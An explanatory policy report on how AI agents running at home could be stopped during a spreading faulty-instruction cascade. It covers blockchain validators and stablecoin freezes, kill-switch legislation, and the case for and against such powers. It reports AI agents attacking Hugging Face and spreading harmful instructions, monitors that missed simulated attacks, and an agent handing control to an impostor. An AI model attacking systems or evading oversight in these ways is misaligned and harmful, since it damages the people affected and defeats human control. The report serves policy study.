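Disconnecting every home for five hours would cost households alone about £1 billion to £1.8 billion at the British values. Shutting down home broadband for the same five hours would gain as much time, unless agents switched to mobile connections, and would leave fridges and medical equipment running. The only added benefit of a power cut is that it would stop an affected agent from deleting files on its owner's computer, unless the agent runs on a laptop with a charged battery.

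## Blockchain validators

A blockchain's validators could refuse an AI agent's payment before it is recorded on the chain, whereas cutting the agent's power can't reverse a payment already made. The agent would keep running after a refusal, so it could still send emails and pass on instructions.

### From a wallet to a final payment

Suppose an agent pays a supplier in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe the usual route:

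1. The agent's wallet, a program that holds a secret key, signs the transaction on the agent's own machine.
2. An access node, a computer connected to the blockchain's network, receives the transaction over the internet and passes it on. Companies such as Infura and Alchemy run large ones, but anyone can run their own.
3. The transaction joins the mempool, a public pool of pending transactions. A sender who wants to keep it private can send it directly to a builder or validator instead.
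4. A builder selects pending transactions and arranges them into a block, in whatever order earns the most.
5. A relay checks the block and tells the next validator in line who built it and how much it pays.
6. That validator, the proposer, chooses a block without seeing its contents. The other validators check the block and vote on it.

Ethereum's software picks a validator at random every 12 seconds to propose the next block, and a block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes. More than 88% of blocks come through builders and relays, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Ethereum Glamsterdam upgrade*, and proposers build the rest themselves.

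Builders and validators can see which addresses a transaction involves, but not whether a person or an agent signed it. They could refuse agents' transactions only if somebody else gave them a list of the agents' addresses.

### Four interventions and the votes they need

Validators deposit cryptocurrency, called stake, and those with more stake have more votes. The share of stake that cooperating validators need depends on the intervention and on the chain's voting rule. Sui and Cosmos Hub, two smaller chains, add transactions to the record only after validators with more than two-thirds of the stake approve them. Ethereum adds blocks to the record before making them final.

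| Intervention | Share needed on Ethereum | Share needed on Sui or Cosmos Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a transaction | Any share of block producers | Any share of block producers |
| Exclude an address | More than half | About a third |
| Halt the chain | Nearly all; a third can stop blocks becoming final | About a third |
| Reverse history | More than half for the last few minutes; broad agreement on new software after that | Broad agreement on new software |

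A block producer that refuses a transaction only keeps it out of its own blocks, so the transaction waits for a producer that accepts it. To exclude an address from Ethereum completely, validators must also vote against other validators' blocks that contain its transactions. With more than half of the votes, they always succeed, because the software follows the branch with the most support. On Sui, validators with a third of the stake can block a transaction by withholding approval, since the rest can't reach the required two-thirds without them.

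The same third could halt Sui or Cosmos Hub by refusing to approve anything. Ethereum would keep running with the remaining validators, but its blocks would stop becoming final for a time.

Reversing a final block on Ethereum would require validators with at least a third of the stake to vote for two conflicting histories, and the software destroys the stake of any that do. People who want to undo older transactions therefore have to persuade validators, exchanges and users to install software with a different history. The Flow blockchain's foundation proposed this in December 2025, after a theft of about $3.9 million. The plan was to erase several hours of transactions, but the foundation dropped it after businesses that connect Flow to other chains objected. It would have duplicated any tokens that people had moved off Flow in those hours and erased any they had moved onto it.

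### Why partial refusal mostly delays

Suppose a fraction p of block producers refuses a transaction, and each block comes from a producer chosen at random. The transaction enters the next block with probability 1 − p. It enters the block after that with probability p(1 − p), and block k with probability p^(k−1)(1 − p). The average wait is the sum of each number of blocks multiplied by its probability:

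expected wait = Σ k × p^(k−1) × (1 − p) = 1/(1 − p) blocks

With a block every 12 seconds, the waits are:

| Share of producers refusing | Average wait in blocks | Average wait in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 seconds |
| 46% | 1.85 | 22 seconds |
| 90% | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

A delay of hours therefore requires almost every producer to refuse. If 46% of producers refuse, only about one transaction in 2,400 is still waiting after ten blocks. If a majority also votes against blocks that contain the transaction, the formula no longer applies and the transaction never gets in.

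### Ethereum after the Tornado Cash sanctions

On 8 August 2022, OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. OFAC said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Tornado Cash consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. Hu and Rong explain that nobody can change or stop a running contract unless its code allows it. Infura and Alchemy soon blocked requests for Tornado Cash at their access nodes, but users could switch to other nodes.

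*Blockchain Censorship* (2023), by Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues, measured how long transactions waited in the mempool before entering a block. It found that 46% of Ethereum blocks came from parties that intended to comply with the sanctions. The average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose 85%, from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November.

The formula also gives an 85% increase when 46% of producers refuse. The match is so close partly by luck, because Ethereum switched from miners to validators between the two measurements, which changed how blocks were made as well as who made them. But the size of the delay is what one would expect if nearly half of the producers refused.

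Even the parties that tried to comply with sanctions were slow and sometimes failed. When OFAC added more Ethereum addresses to its sanctions list on 8 November 2022, the relay run by Flashbots took until 10 November to update its own list, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). The paper also found that every relay that promised to comply let some sanctioned transactions through, although far fewer than other relays did.

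Brownworth and colleagues followed the effects of the sanctions for longer. The number of Tornado Cash transactions fell by about 72% after the announcement, but the share of blocks containing at least one such transaction generally rose over the following months. Cooperation with the sanctions was strongest among users, weaker among builders and weakest among proposers, so the sanctions seem to have worked mainly by discouraging people from using Tornado Cash. An agent carrying out a faulty instruction has no fear of prosecution, so this deterrent would not work on it.

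The study also found that Ethereum's resistance to refusals depended heavily on two builders. After a US court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, and these two then produced over half of the blocks that still had them. If both had also stopped, the transactions would have waited longer. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions tended to pay lower fees, so money doesn't explain why the two builders continued. Brownworth and colleagues attribute their choice to philosophical reasons.

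The Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, sided with Tornado Cash's users on 26 November 2024. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains the reasoning. Sanctions law lets OFAC block property, and a smart contract that can't be changed isn't property because nobody owns or controls it. The Treasury did not appeal. It took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, as Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports. OFAC can still sanction people and companies and list their addresses.

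### Forcing builders to include transactions

Some Ethereum developers want to make even a short delay harder to impose. Their proposal, called FOCIL (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or EIP-7805), would work as follows:

1. For each block, the software picks 16 validators at random.
2. Each of them publishes a list of transactions waiting in the mempool.
3. The builder must include the listed transactions if the block has room.
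4. The other validators vote against a block that leaves them out.

A transaction then needs only one of the 16 to list it. If 46% of validators refused to list it, the chance that all 16 would leave it out would be 0.46^16, or about four in a million. This protection would fail if a majority of validators declined to enforce the lists (step 4).

In *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, Spiesberger (2026) argues that FOCIL would be cheap to defeat because the 16 validators lose nothing if they omit a transaction from their lists. He calculates that bribing all of them would cost less than €2 per block. At 300 blocks an hour, that is under €600 an hour. The briber would also need the builders to leave the transaction out. Under his alternative, a builder who omits a listed transaction forfeits the whole block reward. He estimates that keeping a transaction out for several blocks would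 then cost about ten times as much as under existing proposals.

Developers considered FOCIL for Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade, but deferred it to reduce the work involved, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *hegota timeline* (2025). It became the main feature of the following upgrade, Hegotá. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that at a meeting in late November some developers wanted to drop FOCIL and prepare instead for quantum computers, which could one day break Ethereum's signatures. The developers postponed the decision to a later meeting. Glamsterdam had no launch date on the main network at that point, so FOCIL, which comes one upgrade later, will not protect anyone's transactions soon.

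Glamsterdam will change who can interfere. It moves the auction between builders and proposers into Ethereum's own software, which removes the need for relays and the address lists they apply.

A few builders could delay an address's transactions more easily on BNB Chain, a blockchain founded by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, than on Ethereum. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) explains that only approved builders may bid on BNB Chain, so they filter transactions before the validators see them. Transactions from the public pool also tend to arrive too late to compete.

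### Three chains that did act

Validators on some chains have gone much further than delay, usually to stop a thief from moving stolen money elsewhere:

| Chain | Validators involved | Time taken | Held | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | 26 active validators | Halted for about 8 hours | About $470 million | About $100 million |
| Sui, May 2025 | More than a third of the stake, among 114 validators | Blocked the thief after just over 2 hours | About $162 million | About $60 million |
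| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | At least a third of the stake | Halted for over 24 hours | Over $2.2 million | About $1.9 million |

An attacker used a flaw in a BNB Chain bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, to create two million new tokens. They were nominally worth about $570 million, though selling them all would have lowered the price. BNB Chain's team asked the validators, who were in different time zones, to stop. Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack* gives the Binance founder's estimate that only about $100 million left the chain. The validators restarted the chain with software that blocked the attacker's address.

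Sui's validators froze stolen funds without halting the chain. A thief had taken about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Validators began refusing transactions from the thief's two addresses, and once those refusing held more than a third of the stake, the thief could no longer move anything on Sui. A week later, validators with 90.9% of the stake voted to install software that returned the frozen money without the thief's signature.

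The Cosmos Hub halt protected much less money. Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* reports that an attacker spent $20,199 on tokens to win a vote on Neutron, a related blockchain. The winning proposal, titled "AI Agent Takeover", gave the attacker control of two financial programs that held about $9 million. Nothing in Protos' account suggests that an AI agent carried out the attack. Neutron stopped first, which trapped about $5 million. Cosmos Hub's validators then stopped their chain too, because the attacker had moved tokens there. This held $2.2 million and cut off all Cosmos Hub users for a day.

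In all three cases, the validators could not reach money that was already on another chain, so how quickly they stopped their own chain mattered more than how completely.

### Networks with one operator

Many payments now go through second-layer networks, which process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and record the results on it. One company usually runs a network's sequencer, the computer that orders transactions. The exchange Coinbase, for example, runs the sequencer for Base. A sequencer's operator can delay or exclude transactions from an address without a vote, because no other producer can include them in a later block.

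The sequencer's operator can also halt the network. In June 2024, a thief took about $6.8 million from Velocore, an exchange on the second-layer network Linea. Linea's team stopped its sequencer for about an hour and blocked the thief's addresses, but the thief had already moved some of the money to Ethereum. The team said it wanted to give up this power eventually by letting others run sequencers too.

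If a sequencer refuses a transaction, users can submit it through Ethereum instead. The sequencer must then include it within 12 hours on OP Mainnet and within about 24 hours on Arbitrum One. Both limits are longer than the whole cascade in the test case. Base uses software derived from OP Mainnet's.

This may matter especially for agents. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a payment standard for software that buys services on the web, and much of its early use was on Base. An agent that pays through x402 on Base depends on a single company to process its payments, even if it runs its model at home.

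### Responsible or no longer neutral?

The Sui freeze was controversial even though few people sympathised with the thief. Its supporters argue that validators who can return $162 million to its owners through an open vote would be irresponsible to do nothing. The owners would otherwise lose their money, and the thief has no legitimate claim to it.

Critics reply that users choose a blockchain, and pay its fees, because nobody can decide whose payments to accept. Justin Bons, founder of the investment firm Cyber Capital, called the refusals collusion and said they showed that Sui was centralised. On this view, validators who can block a thief can also block a political opponent, and a government that has seen them do it once may order them to do it again.

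The disagreement is partly about whether the danger comes from validators having the power to block an address or from their using it. Validators with a third of Sui's stake already had that power before May 2025, and declining to use it wouldn't have removed it. But the freeze showed that blocking an address takes about two hours, which makes it harder for validators to tell a court that blocking one customer is impractical.

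A few builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions even though they earned lower fees, which is some evidence that the people who maintain a blockchain's neutrality value it. The episode doesn't show how much ordinary users would pay for that neutrality.

A cascade among agents would be harder for validators to handle than theft. The affected agents sign with their own keys, so their payments are valid, and many unaffected agents may be paying the same addresses for ordinary reasons. Validators would have to rely on someone else's judgement about which payments were harmful.

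### How a halt can deepen a fall in prices

Halting a chain works better against a theft than against a reaction cascade, because in a cascade the halt also stops people from protecting themselves. Suppose an agent deposits ether worth $150 with a lending program and borrows $100. If the ether's value falls below $125, the program lets anyone repay the loan and take the ether at a discount, and the buyer usually sells it at once. Then the chain halts, and the price of ether drops by 20% on exchanges outside the chain, which leaves the deposit worth $120. If the chain were running, the agent could save the deposit by repaying $4. During the halt it can't, and when the chain restarts, buyers compete to seize the deposit before the agent repays.

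If thousands of borrowers are in this position, sales that would have taken place over several hours happen at once, which may push the price down further and trigger more sales. The lending program also relies on an outside service to record prices on the chain. If trading resumes before the service updates the price, someone could borrow against ether at its old, higher value and never repay. Aave, a large lending service, reduces the first problem on some second-layer networks by delaying forced sales for a while after an outage.

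The five-second pause in the 2010 Flash Crash avoided these problems because traders could still change their orders and the futures contract traded nowhere else. A halted blockchain accepts no transactions, while the same tokens keep trading on other exchanges.

Prices differ between markets when money can't move between them, though the effect can be small. Binance stopped withdrawals for about three days after a theft in October 2026. The Block's *Binance* reports that bitcoin then traded on average 0.05% higher there than on two rival exchanges, probably because traders couldn't move coins to close the gap. Binance's customers could still buy and sell throughout, which people on a halted chain cannot do.

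### Stablecoin issuers

A company that issues a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze it without asking validators to refuse transactions. The smart contract behind each major stablecoin includes a list of blocked addresses that the issuer controls. A transaction from a listed address can still enter a block, but the contract rejects the transfer. Circle, which issues USDC, can also stop a listed address from receiving coins, while on Ethereum a listed address can still receive Tether's USDT but can't send it.

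This power operates at the application layer, above the validators, but the issuer still needs them to include the transaction it sends to add an address to the list.

In October 2026, thieves took tokens worth an estimated $6.3 billion from Binance, most of them in about 20 minutes, according to *Hackers steal $6.3bn from Binance in record heist blamed on North Korea* (2026). Issuers quickly froze about half. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million, as Khaleej Times' *Crypto exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion security breach* (2026) reports. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them.

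An issuer can still freeze an address too late. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in May 2025 that Tether needed two separate transactions to freeze an address. Anyone watching the chain could see the first, and in one case the second followed 44 minutes later. AMLBot estimated that owners had used such gaps to move about $78 million since 2017. A thief can also exchange stablecoins for ether before the issuer hears of the theft.

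### Payments in the test case

Nobody has a reliable count of self-hosted agents that pay or trade on a blockchain. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 agents do, each with $500, and the faulty instruction makes an affected agent send all its money to one fixed address. A thief collects the money immediately. Without intervention, the agents lose nearly all of their combined $5 million within ten hours.

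At hour 3, about 600 of the paying agents are affected and $300,000 is gone. If someone then decides to block the address, the loss depends on how long the block takes:

| Who blocks the address | Time until the block takes effect | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The only operator of a second-layer network | Assumed immediate | $0.3 million |
| A stablecoin issuer, at the pace of Tether's slow case | 44 minutes | About $0.75 million |
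| Validators, at the pace of the Sui freeze | 2 hours 20 minutes | About $3.1 million |
| Ethereum relays, at the pace of November 2022 | 2 days | Nearly $5 million |

The first three rows assume that every agent pays on the same network or in the same stablecoin. The relays would save almost nothing even if they acted at once. If 46% of block producers refused, each payment would take about ten seconds longer. All four measures also fail if the agents look up the address on a web page, because the thief can change the address in minutes.

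Halting the chain at hour 3 would stop every payment, including those of people without agents, but the instruction would keep spreading through messages. After a five-hour halt, about 98% of the agents would be affected and ready to pay as soon as the chain restarted, so the halt would save money only if owners used the time to remove the instruction. An agent that rents decentralised hosting with cryptocurrency might also lose its server if it couldn't pay.

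Validators can slow the spread itself only if spreading costs money. Suppose each agent had to make a payment on Ethereum before it could pass the instruction on, perhaps to publish an add-on. If 99% of block producers refused these payments, each payment would take an extra 20 minutes on average. The number of affected agents would then double about every 40 minutes instead of every 30, and starting the refusals at hour 3 would gain about 40 minutes.

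A halt could do more harm than good if the agents are trading. If each of the 10,000 had the loan described above, a 20% fall in the price of ether during the halt would put all their deposits, $1.2 million worth, up for sale at once when the chain restarted. Ethereum's market would absorb that easily, but on a small chain with few buyers the sale could cause prices to fall again.

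## Who may order an interruption, and the case against such powers

Validators, hosting companies and internet providers can all interrupt some agents, but they would usually need someone else to tell them which ones are doing harm. An official order would make a public authority responsible for that decision. Almost no AI law provides for such orders, and there are serious arguments against introducing them.

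### Six places to stop an agent, and forty laws

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a dangerous machine is as much a legal practice as a technical one. The law has to settle what can be stopped, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. These questions are simple for an escalator, where the danger is visible and anyone may press the red button, but people can dispute all of them for an AI agent.

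Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, lists six sites where someone could halt a running agent:

- the model
- the interfaces through which the agent's program uses tools and other services
- the server that runs the program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors
- the power supply

Halting any one part of an agent stops it only partially. If the model stops answering, for example, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received.

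The list assumes that different companies control different sites. When an agent runs at home with a local model, the model, both kinds of server and the processor are in one machine with one owner. That leaves the outside services, the power supply and the internet connection, which isn't on the list.

Perez then examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. Perez counts these as three of the six sites, but four is the better count because his list has two kinds of server.

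The Korean law comes closest to reaching a home agent. It lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to carry out an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. An agent's owner might count as a user, but the agency would first have to find the owner. The EU law requires a stop function in high-risk systems but gives no public authority the power to use it.

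A lack of legal authority may not be the main obstacle to stopping AI agents. Perez also studied 1,213 reported AI incidents, and nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent, 506 lacked the legal authority for one. But among the 35 of these cases that involved autonomous systems, 30 lacked the technology. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so the evidence about software is thin. Two language models did most of the classification.

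To fill the legal gap, Perez proposes emergency orders to infrastructure operators, such as companies that supply computing power or host models. The agency that oversees the system could issue one when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to:

- identify the activity to stop and limit disruption to other users
- give reasons
- expire after a short period fixed by law, unless the agency shows again that it is necessary
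- state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met

Anyone affected by an order could seek prompt review. Every company whose help is needed to stop a system would also need a binding plan before the system goes into use. A hosting company could follow such a plan, but nobody approves a home installation of OpenClaw before it starts. Unless the law also covered internet providers, the orders would mainly reach the 40,000 rented servers in the test case.

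### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

A bill in the US Congress takes a different approach, with orders addressed to AI companies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would apply to a company only if it meets three conditions:

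- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". These incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a system pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and the department would have no direct access to its servers. Defying an order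 could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill wouldn't cover a person running an open-weight model at home, because they don't offer it to anyone else or earn $500 million from it. It also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. It might cover a large company that publishes a model's weights and sells access to the same model, but that company could stop only the copies on its own servers, so none of the 100,000 agents in the test case would stop.

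The Secretary would have to revise the definitions every year, taking into account how developers release their models' weights, so a later rule could lower the thresholds. Such a rule could not remove the exemption for personal use, which is in the bill itself, but that exemption doesn't cover a small business that uses an agent for profit.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027; otherwise he would have to introduce it again. The article also questions whether the bill would apply to another incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it excludes structured testing and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

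### Older powers over communications

Some general emergency laws cover infrastructure without mentioning AI. The broadest American one is section 606 of Title 47 of the US Code, which dates from 1934. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, but can close facilities for "wire communication" only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The power over wires ends six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if Congress chooses. The government must compensate the owners.

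Congress wrote these rules for telegraphs, telephones and broadcasting, and how far they apply to the internet is unsettled. On a plain reading, a cascade that began by accident would not justify closing cable networks, because there would be no threat of war. The president might be able to close mobile networks, which use radio, but most home agents would stay online by cable. If the power to close cable networks did apply, using it would disconnect everyone on the closed network.

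British law sets a lower threshold. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a provider's network or service to protect the public from a threat to safety or health. The provider can object afterwards. This power also applies to whole services and doesn't help anyone find the agents.

| Power | Who receives the order | Trigger | Time limit | Agents it could reach in the test case |
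|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 606, for wires | Communication networks | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends | Potentially all, along with everyone else |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | An incident that has already occurred | None | None |
| Perez's proposal | Infrastructure operators | Serious, imminent harm | A short period, renewable | 40,000, or more if it includes internet providers |

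Congress has debated a narrower replacement before. In 2010 three senators proposed emergency powers over critical networks, with measures that would expire after 30 days unless renewed. They argued that section 606 already gave the president broader and vaguer authority. Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch. After Egypt shut down its internet in January 2011, the senators added a sentence stating that no official had the authority to shut down the internet in the United States. Congress passed neither version.

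### Knowing when to act

An official with the power to order an interruption must still decide whether a cascade is real and serious enough to justify using it. RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, four times. Participants played a committee of the National Security Council, and they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else.

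Many participants in the RAND exercise thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that responding to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis. These opinions were reactions to an invented scenario in which RAND had specified the wide spread, so the exercise is better evidence of how officials might disagree than of how an attack would unfold.

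A purely defensive interruption requires less certainty about the source of an attack than retaliation against another country, where a government has to know who is responsible. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. A hosting company can likewise pause a server that is attacking others without knowing whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty add-on.

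Making a pause the default can also save time. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, which is long enough for one doubling in the test case.

The rule works only if the alarms are good. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed to be hard to spot. Still, both companies can at least watch agents on their own systems, while nobody can watch an agent in a private home that way.

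### Containing an incident and recovering from it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers how to respond once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, but not how to detect them. For adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it, the paper recommends deliberate escalation, from isolating particular systems to cutting power. For accidental incidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for human oversight, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like the trading pause in the 2010 Flash Crash.

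A quick reset wouldn't end the cascade in the test case, because the agents would still have the faulty instruction. Gruetzemacher allows for this by dividing the response into two steps. Containment restricts the system through the data centres, networks and power it depends on. Threat neutralisation then removes the cause, and must come before anyone relaxes the containment. In the test case, this means removing the instruction from every agent or updating the agents to reject it. An emergency order that expired before then would only delay the cascade, so a law should require a repair plan along with the order.

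Recovery has to deal with the damage from both the shutdown and the AI. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by its speed and by whether governments can still function and societies can still choose their future. He argues that preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies would make officials more willing to authorise a shutdown. These preparations might also make officials more willing to authorise an unnecessary shutdown.

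He expects circuit breakers to meet little political opposition, which is plausible for a switch inside one company's system. But his measures for more serious accidents include dividing up a country's network, and many people would oppose giving a government that power.

### The case for neutral infrastructure

Many digital-rights groups want the companies beneath the application layer to stay out of decisions about what their customers do. In December 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 50 other organisations published the joint statement *Protect the Stack*, which asks infrastructure companies to avoid policing content except in rare cases. A social network can delete one post, but a registrar or internet provider usually has to cut off a whole site or customer. The customer may receive no explanation and have no other provider to turn to. These groups predict results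 like the overblocking in Italy and Spain.

A further worry is that using such a power once invites more demands to use it. Cloudflare dropped a neo-Nazi site in 2017 and an extremist forum in 2019. In August 2022 the company said that authoritarian governments had since asked it far more often to drop human-rights organisations, sometimes quoting its own reasons. A few days later it nevertheless blocked another site, Kiwi Farms, citing an immediate threat to human life.

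Governments already misuse powers over networks, and legal safeguards don't always prevent it. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. India cut off the internet in Kashmir in August 2019 and didn't restore fast mobile service until February 2021. Indian rules already required a committee to review each shutdown order within five working days. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that orders must be public, proportionate and limited in time, yet the restrictions lasted another 13 months.

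The argument is weaker when an agent is attacking other computers. The EU's rules on open internet access, for example, let providers manage traffic to protect the security of their networks and customers' devices. Isolating a household whose agent is breaking into servers is closer to stopping malware than to censorship. But an instruction that spreads from agent to agent is ordinary text, so a company searching for it must read people's messages.

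### The case for private computing

People who run a model at home often do so because they don't want a company or government to see their documents or decide what the model may answer. A general power to stop agents threatens that privacy and control even if officials never use it, because they need some way to find the agents. That could mean registering owners, inspecting computers or requiring chip licences. These measures would burden every owner, and a criminal could evade them by using an unregistered machine. Defining an agent is also hard, since a short script that calls a model and sends email could qualify.

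This view has shaped legislation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't switch off other people's copies, and the final version applied the requirement only to copies under the developer's control. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law, which lets the state restrict the lawful use of privately owned computers only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety.

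The Montana test leaves some room for emergency orders. It would probably allow an order to isolate a particular machine that is attacking a hospital, but probably not an order to stop every home processor in the state.

### Banning agents that have no owner, or identifying them

Every agent in the test case has an owner, but some future agents may not. Hu and Rong, for example, discuss ownerless agents that pay for their own servers. Governments may want to ban these agents, but a ban could make them more dangerous, because an agent that can't earn money lawfully may pay for its computing through theft or blackmail. Drug prohibition similarly left a profitable trade to criminals.

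The alternative is to give every agent a permanent identifier. Businesses could see whether an agent acts for a named person or for nobody. They could refuse to deal with agents that had committed crimes and freeze their money, while law-abiding agents could keep working. The rules could still bar ownerless agents from buying houses or operating heavy machinery. People would have to identify themselves to rent large amounts of computing power, though they could still speak anonymously online.

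This works only on agents that plan ahead and have something to lose. An agent that blindly follows a faulty instruction won't be deterred by the risk to its reputation. Identifiers could still help in the test case, because a messaging service could warn the owners of affected agents or suspend only their accounts. But a home agent can log in with its owner's password and appear to be a person. Many local-AI users fear a register that links every agent to its owner, and nobody has yet built one.

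### The case for a narrow power prepared in advance

Without a suitable law, officials who need to act quickly will use whatever law is available. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access didn't return until 1 July. The government never published the directive or any specific security finding. Perez reports that Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe systems through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

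Voluntary action avoids government power but can leave gaps, as the Conficker coalition found when it could not compel anyone to join. Orders can also be faked. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over control because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A criminal who imitated an emergency order might get a hosting company to stop a hospital's servers. Officials and companies therefore need to agree in advance how to verify an order.

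In a fast cascade, court review will come too late to prevent a mistake. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary has five more days to answer while the order stays in force. The cascade in the test case would be over long before then. Protection therefore has to come from limits in the law itself on what an order may cover and how long it may last. A one-day limit would still cover the whole cascade. Kashmir's experience suggests that someone other than the issuing agency should have to approve any renewal.

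A narrow law reduces the risk of misuse only if it replaces the broader powers. If section 606 stayed as it is, a president could try to use it to get around the new limits.

### Selectivity, misuse and the chance of a severe cascade

A simple comparison makes the disagreement more precise. A new power is worth having if:

q × B > F + M

Here q is the yearly chance of a cascade severe enough to need an order, and B is the harm an order would prevent. F is the average yearly harm from mistaken orders, and M is the average yearly harm from deliberate misuse.

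One power lets officials cut the electricity to every home for five hours, which would cost households about £1.4 billion each time. Another lets them pause only the rented servers that seem to be affected. Suppose they use the first by mistake once in 20 years and the second by mistake once every two years, and that each mistaken pause costs £5 million. The assumed values of B are also only illustrative.

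| Power | Harm prevented in a severe cascade (B) | Yearly benefit if q is 1% | Yearly benefit if q is 0.1% | Yearly cost of mistakes (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut electricity to every home | £5 billion | £50 million | £5 million | £70 million |
| Pause affected rented servers | £1 billion | £10 million | £1 million | £2.5 million |

The power over electricity is not worth having at either the higher or the lower chance of a cascade, even before counting the cost of misuse. The power over servers is worth having only if the chance of a cascade is the higher one and misuse costs less than £7.5 million a year.

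Digital-rights groups tend to expect a high F because infrastructure companies have often blocked the wrong people, while supporters of emergency orders expect better targeting. Hosting companies could narrow this disagreement by running drills and publishing how many servers they paused by mistake. Estimating q is much harder because nobody has recorded a severe cascade among self-hosted agents, and the July attack ran on one company's computers.

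M depends on who holds the power, so the same law could be reasonable in one country and dangerous in another. It also depends on how much the power adds to what the holder can already do. A government that can already order a hosting company to suspend a customer gains little from a one-day power to pause named servers, but it would gain much more from a power to disconnect every home.
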